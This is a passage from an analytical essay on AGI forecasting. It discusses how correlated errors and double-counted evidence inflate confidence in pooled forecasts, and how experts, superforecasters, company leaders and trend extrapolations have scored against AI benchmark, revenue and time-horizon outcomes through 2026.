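When forecasts have correlated errors, their agreement can make their average look more accurate than it is. Suppose six forecasts of a date each have a typical error of 10 years, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Because the forecasts share much of their error, they differ from one another less than they differ from the truth, and their spread would be about 6.3 years. An analyst who assumed they were independent would divide that spread by the square root of six and report a typical error of about 2.6 years for the average, when it is actually 8.2 years.

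A bias that every source shares is worse still, because averaging doesn't reduce it. Suppose every source has a bias of 10 years too early, plus an independent error that is typically another 10 years. The typical total error is about 14 years for one source and 10.05 years for the average of a hundred. The independent errors have nearly cancelled out, so the average looks precise, but it is still about 10 years too early.

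However, two forecasts can move together without having correlated errors. Two good thermometers in the same garden rise and fall together because they both measure the temperature. Correlated errors are what matter, and they are much harder to detect before anyone knows the answer.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Counting the same evidence more than once is a bigger risk for people who multiply likelihood ratios (how many times more likely each piece of evidence is if AGI is near than if it is not) than for people who average. Multiplying repeated evidence distorts the resulting probability itself, while averaging it only makes the result seem more accurate than it is.

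METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed could be counted several times when forecasts are pooled. Suppose the estimate is three times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. Three well-known forecasters read it, and each announces an earlier date for AGI. Someone who starts from even odds and treats the three announcements as separate evidence multiplies 3 × 3 × 3 and gets 27 to 1, or 96%. Because all three announcements rest on the same estimate, they justify odds of only 3 to 1, or 75%.

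The correct rule is to multiply the first ratio by the ratio for the second piece of evidence *given that the first is already known*, and so on. An announcement that any reader of METR's report would have made has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the probability. If one of the forecasters had also checked the estimate against her own data, the ratio for her announcement might be a little more than 1.

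The same correction applies to six streams that each show a sign twice as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. With a correlation of 0.6, the six count as 1.5 sources under the simple model above, so the odds are 2 to the power of 1.5, or 2.8 to 1, which is a probability of 74%. The probability would be 67% with a single stream and 98% with six independent ones.

### What independence has to mean

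Scientists relied on agreement between different kinds of evidence long before anyone forecast AI. William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher of science, used the word "consilience" for cases in which a theory drawn from one class of facts also explains another. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, accounted for both the orbits of the planets and the slow wobble of the Earth's axis.

The best-known case of many methods agreeing on a number is Jean Perrin's work on molecules in the early twentieth century. He compared estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Some came from the jittering of particles in water, others from the blue of the sky or from radioactive decay. The estimates roughly agreed, and many remaining sceptics accepted that atoms exist. The agreement was persuasive because it would otherwise have been a strange coincidence.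 A mistake in the theory of how air scatters light would have skewed the estimate from the sky without skewing the one from radioactive decay by the same amount.

Philosophers call a result robust if it survives a change of method or assumptions. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that if several models simplify the world in different ways and still give the same result, the result probably doesn't come from any one simplification. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the models might all agree because they share a false assumption. Both points seem right, so when several sources agree, it makes sense to ask, for each way their conclusion could be wrong, whether at least one of them would then have given a different answer.

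Sources aren't independent in this sense just because they have different names, staff or mathematics. They can also be independent with respect to one mistake but not another. A betting market doesn't use a survey's wording, so agreement between the two is good evidence that the wording didn't produce the survey's result. But their agreement doesn't help rule out the possibility that people in both were overimpressed by the same chatbot.

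Dietrich and List's distinction leads to the same conclusion mathematically. Agreement justifies more confidence than any one source had only to the extent that the sources hold separate information. If they all hold the same information and agree on a probability, the group should adopt that probability.

### The RAND argument from agreement

In their April 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues argue that the consistent shift to earlier dates "across independent methods strengthens the signal". The methods are surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and the shift is clear in all three. The survey's date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the Metaculus median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The biological anchors model originally gave about 2050, and analysts using newer data in it get about 2030.

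The agreement between the methods carries some weight because some mistakes that affect one method can't affect another. For example, a low survey response rate can't affect Metaculus, and thin trading in a market can't affect a model of computing power. If only the surveys had moved, it would be reasonable to suspect a quirk of the questionnaire, but the agreement with other methods mostly removes that suspicion.

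Pooling protects much less against the mistakes that matter most, which are those the sources share. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on prediction platforms often jump to earlier dates after major model releases. ChatGPT, the likely cause of the survey's big shift, surprised researchers as much as everyone else, according to 80,000 Hours. Epoch AI notes that Samotsvety's forecast also moved much earlier at about that time, largely because its members had come to prefer models based on the details of current AI over those based on long-run historical rates. This brought the forecasters closer to the modellers, who revise their inputs when they see the same releases, and the same charts of computing power and test scores, as everybody else.

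By the test of the previous section, the forecasts of researchers, bettors and modellers are close to being a single source on how far language models are from AGI. Suppose language models are much further from AGI than they look, perhaps because they are good at whatever people can easily test. Researchers would still be impressed, bettors would follow the news, and modellers would assume faster progress in their calculations. All three groups would have moved their forecasts to earlier dates, just as they did.

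As a rough illustration, suppose each method's shift, taken alone, is twice as likely if AGI is nearer than people used to think. Three independent shifts would take someone from even odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the three count as only 1.15 independent sources, and the odds are about 2.2 to 1, or 69%, compared with 67% from one method alone. The 0.8 is a guess, but with any correlation above 0.5, the three count as fewer than 1.5 independent sources.

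People were right to change their minds after ChatGPT and its successors, because the models' performance was real evidence about AI. But a forecaster who has already taken that performance into account should hardly change their forecast again on hearing that others have noticed it too.

Other support in the report has a similar weakness. Sarma and colleagues cite an "independent European policy assessment" that found AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, but they say it reviewed the same evidence, and RAND published both reports. They rate the shift as robust and note that their ratings cover consistency and independence, not predictive accuracy, so if the independence is doubtful, part of the rating is too.

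Shifts toward later dates are also informative. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date from around 2027 to around 2030, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said AGI was a decade away. In the year to February 2026, the Metaculus dates for a 25% and a 50% chance both moved two years later. Sarma and colleagues reasonably reply that these changes are small compared with the previous shifts toward sooner dates. Still, forecasters who move their dates later at about the same time are probably responding to the same things.

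The correlation between these methods' errors on AGI will remain a guess until AGI arrives or conspicuously fails to. Errors on nearer questions are starting to come in, and the early ones underestimate the pace of progress, even though they come from two groups with different skills who were asked in different ways. The 2022 survey's date for simple Python programs was too late, and the superforecasters in that year's tournament underestimated how fast training compute would grow.

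## How experts' and forecasters' predictions about AI have scored

Forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet, but enough questions about nearer milestones have resolved to compare the accuracy of the people who answered them. Most of these questions are about test scores, and nearly every group underestimated how fast those would improve.

### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the most direct comparison of experts and superforecasters, because both groups answered the same questions at the same time, just before ChatGPT was released. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

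| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Scored as four yes-or-no forecasts, these predictions have an average Brier score of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. That comparison is a bit harsh, because all four events happened, and always answering 50% does badly on the many questions where nothing happens. The four results also depend on the same advances in language models, so they may amount to only one or two independent trials.

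Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

The results on climate technology help explain why the experts did better on AI but not overall. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the result was 0.01 million. The experts predicted more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Different experts answered the two sets of questions, so this pattern may be a coincidence, but it is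 a reason not to credit the experts' lead on AI entirely to their knowledge of AI.

The tournament also supports the easier claim about pooling, that it improves on individual forecasts. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. Educated members of the public did far worse than either group, scoring at about the third percentile of participants.

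The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the organisers could not use that accuracy, as they had hoped, to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. One question due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by then. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, and the tournament's results so far provide little evidence about which forecast is better.

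An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

### The AI Digest survey

Forecasters did much better in a survey about 2025 run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project together analysed the answers of the 421 respondents. In the first half of the survey, respondents predicted the best score AI would reach on each of five tests by the end of the year.

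| Test | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code that the AI system starts with, and 1 is a standard set by human experts.

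The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, the one for SWE-Bench Verified was seven points too high, and the one for Cybench was clearly wrong. Epoch AI originally called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, based on a result of 66.3%, but the forecast was nearly 13 points too low against the corrected figure. OSWorld is also awkward to forecast because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

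The survey's nearly perfect median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it fell between one group's median that was much too low and another's that was somewhat too high. In late 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, an interim check of the survey, says this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. The median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high.

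Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and about a third did. Over the five tests, about 81% of these ranges contained the result, so they were very well calibrated, much better than those of Carlini's readers. For the combined revenue of three AI companies, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer, mostly because revenue grew much faster than respondents expected.

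#### Risks and public concern

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The company rated each of four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical.

| Risk | Change in rating | Median probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Acting autonomously | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
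| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The three resolved forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to every question. Respondents were right that better coding would raise the first two ratings. On the third, many argued that a model was unlikely to invent a truly new threat, and they seem to have been right. But a model could also receive the higher rating by giving meaningful help to someone with basic scientific training, and they didn't expect that so soon.

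Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, however. The median respondent predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how closely others follow it.

#### Who the respondents were

The AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and they were not typical AI researchers. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, whereas in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which defined HLMI the same way, the 50% date was 2047. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

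The survey found no evidence that people who expect HLMI soon are better at forecasting AI. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted results on the five tests slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). One reason may be that people who agree about test scores can disagree about how much the scores matter. Someone can expect a model to ace every programming test next year and still think HLMI is decades away, because real work is messier than the tests.

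The respondents also had an easier task than the participants in the 2022 tournament. They forecast about a year ahead rather than two or three, and the survey included the latest scores.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) fixes several weaknesses of one-off surveys. The same people answer every month, so a shift in the median is more likely to mean that they changed their minds than that the sample changed. Each question comes with an explanation of how it will resolve, and some resolve as early as the end of 2025. Panellists earn more for accurate forecasts, under a scoring rule that rewards them for stating what they believe.

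*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. To find experts, the team listed highly cited computer scientists, researchers with top-rated conference papers, leading economists, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. Of the roughly 4,000 people listed, 280 had completed at least one survey, and others joined after a colleague recommended them. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, nearly three times as long as the AI Impacts questionnaire took.

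About 7% of those invited took part, so the respondents may not be representative. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who replied, while staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who replied. Weighting the answers to correct for both differences barely changed the results.

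#### FrontierMath

In its first round, in summer 2025, LEAP asked panellists to predict the best score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, which exclude the hardest problems. It showed them the best score at the time, 19%.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Median member of the public | 27% | 38% | 50% |

Superforecasters gave much the same answers as the experts.

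Within weeks of the experts' forecast, in August, a Google model scored 29%, close to what they had expected for December. The best score was about 40% at the end of 2025, and Todd reports that it reached 94% by September 2026. The typical expert had given a one-in-four chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030. AI passed the median forecast for 2030 in under a quarter of the time the experts had allowed.

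The panel's forecast for the end of 2025 was also less accurate than the AI Digest's 40%, although the panellists answered months later and had more information. Different starting points could partly explain this. The AI Digest's later respondents saw OpenAI's own figure of 24% for o3, while LEAP used Epoch AI's independent measurements, which tend to be lower. But a five-point difference in the starting point doesn't obviously explain why the panel's forecast was nine points lower, when the panellists had seen how quickly scores were rising.

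One panellist noted that scores on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023, and thought a similar jump could take FrontierMath to 70–80% or more by 2028, but progress was even faster. The 23% of experts who expected a score of at least 90% by 2030 were much closer to the truth than the panel's median.

#### LiveCodeBench Pro

The panel's forecasts of AI performance on hard programming problems went out of date even sooner. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey's close, matching the forecast for 2030.

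This score is noisier than it appears, because the hard section had only 15 problems and each one solved adds almost seven percentage points. As a reader of the institute's post pointed out, each of the four best earlier models had solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd gives the best score by the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight of the 15 problems. Even allowing for this noise, 14% was not a good forecast for the end of 2026.

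#### What the panel expects now

By spring 2026, the panel had seen AI exceed many of its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of the panel from that April and May. The survey defined AGI as a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

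Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the date by which it has an overall 50% chance of arriving is later than 2050. With an 80% chance of arrival this century, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, somewhere around 2057. The superforecasters' conditional median was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'.

Experts who expected a score on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark to take five years saw it reached in about one. That gives them some reason to wonder whether their other dates are also too late, though it doesn't show that their AGI forecasts are wrong.

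### The AI Impacts milestones

The AI Impacts surveys go back further, so more of their predicted dates have passed. In early 2023, Alexander checked what 352 researchers had said in 2016 about 32 milestones, and concluded that overall they got the pace "just right". By then AI could write high school essays, but it still couldn't fold laundry or play Angry Birds to the survey's standard.

The 2022 survey did worse than the 2016 survey, although its respondents had six more years of evidence. They moved the predicted date of the typical milestone three years later, shortly before progress in language models sped up, and some of their dates were for things AI could already do. The field's forecasts were about right in 2016 and were then revised in the wrong direction, which suggests that experts don't have a fixed bias that a user could subtract.

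Some near-term dates from the 2023 survey look reasonable. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model by 2028. Both are probably feasible already, given the length of programming tasks that models could finish in 2026, so the dates were at worst a little late.

#### Open problems in mathematics

The largest known miss is the December 2024 survey's forecast that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. The *Economist*, which Todd cites, reported that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

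A forecast of even odds by 2054 leaves some chance of a much earlier solution, so one early success doesn't refute it by itself. If a researcher thought the chance was the same every year, even odds after 30 years would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, but if the first solution had been a fluke, hundreds of others would not have followed it within weeks.

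The LEAP experts came closer than the AI Impacts survey. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the panel's results gives a median of 20% for substantial help with a highly complex problem by the end of 2030. Together, the two medians imply even odds in the late 2030s, about 15 years earlier than the AI Impacts survey. However, LEAP counted substantial help and the AI Impacts survey did not, and the LEAP panel answered in the second half of 2025, after AI had progressed further.

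Hardly anyone did well on this question. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by December 2027. He expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted the breakthroughs. Schmidt made his prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

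The milestones that have already arrived are a biased sample of the survey's 39, because only the early ones can be judged so far. The survey's overall record will depend on when the rest arrive.

### Todd's ranking

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had mostly overestimated it slightly. Someone who assumed that what the leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

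The 2022 tournament fits the first part of this ranking, since experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI results. LEAP fits it less well. Its experts and superforecasters gave similar answers on FrontierMath, and by spring 2026 the superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did. Since the previous summer, the superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. They may have been slow to take AI seriously but quicker to change their minds afterwards. If so, a ranking based on older forecasts is a poor guide to whom to trust now.

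Todd's comparison is also less formal than the tournament, because the groups mostly answered different questions, and company leaders chose what to predict and rarely gave probabilities. Progress was rapid throughout the period, so a slower 18 months could have reversed the groups' ranking.

One of his examples of an underestimate is partly due to a bad starting figure. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of American work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But they had seen a baseline of 2%, from an early version of a study, and Murphy and colleagues now put the baseline at 4.1%. The forecasters had expected use to double and it rose by about 40%, so they overestimated growth even though their forecast of the level was too low.

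#### How far ahead were the optimists?

The *AI 2027* scenario contains many dated numbers, so it allows a more exact check on people who expected rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared it with what happened in 2025 and found that measured progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%, using later data. A year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months at 65% of its pace and 16 months at 75%.

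The figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions into categories first gives 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the grouped version, which makes their forecast look less accurate. Todd uses a range of 70–90%. By any of these figures, the scenario overestimated the pace of progress, but by much less than the median LEAP expert underestimated it on FrontierMath. But FrontierMath is a single test on which AI did unusually well, while the scenario's grade covers many kinds of measurement.

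### Predictions that were too fast

Company leaders have made some conspicuous mistakes. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and by September it had settled five of its 11. Only one had come true, the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were:

- Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025
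- Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- the prediction by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by about 2021

The scoring method partly explains why a success rate of one in five seems incompatible with Todd's claim that leaders were only a little too fast. Suppose a leader is 95% sure that something will happen by the end of 2025, a sceptic gives it a 5% chance, and it happens in March 2026. The leader's Brier score is 0.90 and the sceptic's is 0.0025. But if the sceptic expected it in 2035, the leader was far closer on the date. Hit-or-miss scoring counts the leader's forecast as a miss even though it was only three months out, while Todd's rule of thumb counts it as almost correct.

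That defense doesn't work for all four predictions, since radiologists were still working in 2026, five years after Hinton's date. The ledger also contains only five predictions, deliberately chosen because they were the most prominent, and such predictions are likely to be bolder than average. It gives good reason to doubt famous predictions of imminent change, but it is weak evidence about how well company leaders predict in general.

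Some cautious predictions about what AI agents could do have also held up. *Hurtling through 2026* checks its author's earlier list of tasks that agents might still be unable to do. One task was organising a typical wedding for 100 guests, including finding a venue, negotiating with caterers and keeping track of replies. The author judged this prediction very far from refuted, reasoning that people would pay for such a service and that news of the first wedding planned entirely by AI would have spread. The author found it unclear whether an agent could plan a child's birthday party, since it might manage with more setup and expense than a party is worth. By contrast, in *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor marks as false her 2023 forecast that AI would still fail at word puzzles people find easy.

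The cautious forecasters have done best so far on the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and it has had none. This prediction was easier than it sounds, because employment rarely changes much in 18 months whatever happens to technology. Still, the forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores were right about jobs, while anyone who inferred large job losses from the rise in those scores would have been wrong.

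Forecasters disagree more sharply about employment over longer periods. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert expects the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if earlier trends continued. A quarter of the experts expect it to fall by more than 4%. Wladawsky-Berger contrasts the panel's median with industry leaders' predictions that overall unemployment will reach at least 10–20% by 2030. The panel also made forecasts for the end of 2027, so the first of its employment forecasts can be scored in about a year.

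## Trend lines and experts on the same questions

So far, forecasters can compare trend lines with expert predictions on only a handful of AI questions, mostly from 2025 and 2026. Researchers in medicine and energy have run better tests, and their results give some idea of what to expect in AI.

### Formulas against clinicians

A psychologist predicting whether a patient will relapse can weigh the test results and case history in her head, or put them into a formula. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared the two approaches across 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in only 6–16%.

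So using a formula rarely reduces accuracy much and often improves it. These studies tested ways of combining information, so they are more relevant to pools than to single trends, and their results support pools with a fixed rule. Someone who judges by eye how far Eliot's six streams of evidence agree is using the same method as the clinicians.

The advantage may be smaller for AGI, because there are no past cases from which to learn a formula's weights. The formulas were also compared mostly with individual clinicians. A survey's median already removes much of the noise in individual judgements, so a formula has less left to remove.

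### Energy costs

Energy technologies are a closer match for AI, because forecasters of both want to know how fast the technology will improve. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, in which specialists give a range for a future cost. The model forecasts came from four methods based on two rules. Cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles under Wright's law, and by a fixed percentage every year under a general form of Moore's law.

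CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a co-author's institute, reports that the models' medians were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies. If the two methods were equally good, the models would do at least this well about 11% of the time, so the medians alone are weak evidence that the models are better. The ranges are stronger evidence, because the models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. Each range ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so it should have had a 90% chance of containing the actual cost.

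Both sides were too pessimistic, however, with medians above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. Wright's law shows how this could happen. If each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, three doublings in ten years reduce it to 51% of its starting value. If subsidies speed up production so that it doubles five times, the cost falls to 33%. An analyst who knew the 20% rate but expected only three doublings would forecast too high a cost.

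If AI followed a similar pattern, trends would predict progress better than experts but still underestimate it whenever something new sped it up. The energy study is weak evidence for this, because its forecasts covered at most ten years and many of the same forces affected the six technologies. CMCC reports that the researchers warn against concluding that models are better in all or most cases.

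Later energy research suggests a way to divide the work between experts and data. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method from Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, instead of estimating future costs. Experts can judge both reliably. A model then uses data on other technologies to turn the ratings into a rate of cost reduction. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

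In an AI version of the energy model, researchers might identify what current systems fail at, and a formula would estimate when those failures will be fixed. But the energy model works because people have seen many other technologies get cheaper. We have no similar set of past technologies from which to estimate how many years a weakness in AI usually takes to fix.

### The 80% time horizon in 2026

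METR's time horizon allows a direct comparison between trend lines and expert forecasts. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. It told panellists that the longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

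The end of the year was 8.4 months away. By then, the horizon would reach 3.4 hours if it doubled every seven months, as it had on average since 2019, or 6.4 hours if it doubled every four months. The experts' median matches the older trend almost exactly, so extending that trend would have worked just as well as asking them.

METR's published doubling times are for the 50% horizon, and range from 196 days since 2019 down to 89 days since 2024. A rough check suggests that the 80% horizon has recently grown about as fast. In August 2025, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a series of forum posts. In May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is 2.9 doublings in nine months, or one about every three months.

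METR had changed its tasks in between, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If GPT-5's 80% horizon rose by the same proportion, the doubling time is four months instead of three. Two models are a weak basis for a trend, but they fit the faster rates much better than the seven-month one. The easy stretch that Fithian found in METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes probably doesn't explain the speed, since most of this growth happened above 30 minutes.

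METR published the Mythos figure on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was only 18 minutes longer than a value already measured. An analyst who extended the trend from 1.5 hours would have had the same problem, because the starting value matters as much here as the doubling time.

| Doubling time | End of 2026, from 1.5 hours on 20 April | End of 2026, from 3.1 hours on 8 May |
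|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 4 months | 6.4 hours | 12 hours |
| 89 days | 10.9 hours | 19.6 hours |

Todd, a panellist, predicted 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, and thought in October that this was on track. Given later models, the panel's 3.4 hours looks clearly too low, but it is harder to say by how much. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's measurements of newer models. That update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America, so its results are not strictly comparable with the 1.5 hours that panellists saw.

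#### Eight hours by 2030

The panel also predicted when a model would first succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If task length doubles every seven months from 1.5 hours in April 2026, it reaches eight hours in September 2027, or in February 2027 if the starting point is the Mythos figure.

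The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. An expert whose median date for an eight-hour horizon is 2030 has a median forecast of eight hours for the horizon in 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight in 2030 takes 1.2 doublings, which implies a doubling time of about two and a half to three years. The typical expert apparently expected the old trend to hold until the end of 2026 and then slow by a factor of four or five.

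Many panellists seem to have thought about recent growth when the question was about December, and about how hard an eight-hour task sounds when it was about a distant year, whereas a formula would at least have given consistent answers. There may be good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of computing power, but that explanation seems less likely.

#### How much of the trend is measurement error?

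In the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. A systematic error in the task times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

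If every horizon is 40% too short, the growth rate stays the same, so extrapolating the trend can still correctly forecast METR's next published figure. The error matters when someone uses the horizon to say what AI can do at work. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time.

### Revenue

For revenue, the trend looks like a better predictor than the forecasters, but partly because of hindsight. Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that threefold growth, the top of the range many respondents mentioned, would have raised revenue from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion to $19.2 billion.

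The survey gave respondents a different starting figure, $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Tripling that gives $14.1 billion, which is less accurate than their median forecast. An analyst who noticed the date could have allowed for 16 months of growth instead of 12 and reached about $20 billion. So the trend is more accurate than the median here only if the person using it checks the data more carefully than most respondents did.

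Even $20 billion was a third too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold that year. Epoch AI thinks respondents confusing annualized revenue with the lower full-year total explains little of the error. Of the 33 people who gave reasons, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full-year total.

Forecasters made much the same mistake about 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, about three times the 2025 figure, which also includes xAI. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Extrapolating 2025's exceptional growth would have given only about $76 billion by the end of July. Todd may have overcorrected, since he predicted $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 and later thought this might be too high.

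### Test scores

Ho and colleagues tested their capability scale by fitting a trend to models from before September 2024 and extending it forward. Progress over the next year slightly exceeded the projection. They attribute the difference to reasoning models, which began to appear that month and include every model that later advanced the frontier.

The forecast may have been more than "slightly" too low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 1.81 on their capability scale, and GPT-5 reached 2.65 about 14 months later. At the pace they found before April 2024, the best model would have reached only about 2.2 by then, which is below the score of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. By this rough calculation, the forecast was about eight months behind. Their own line may have been steeper, because they fitted it to more models and included the summer of 2024.

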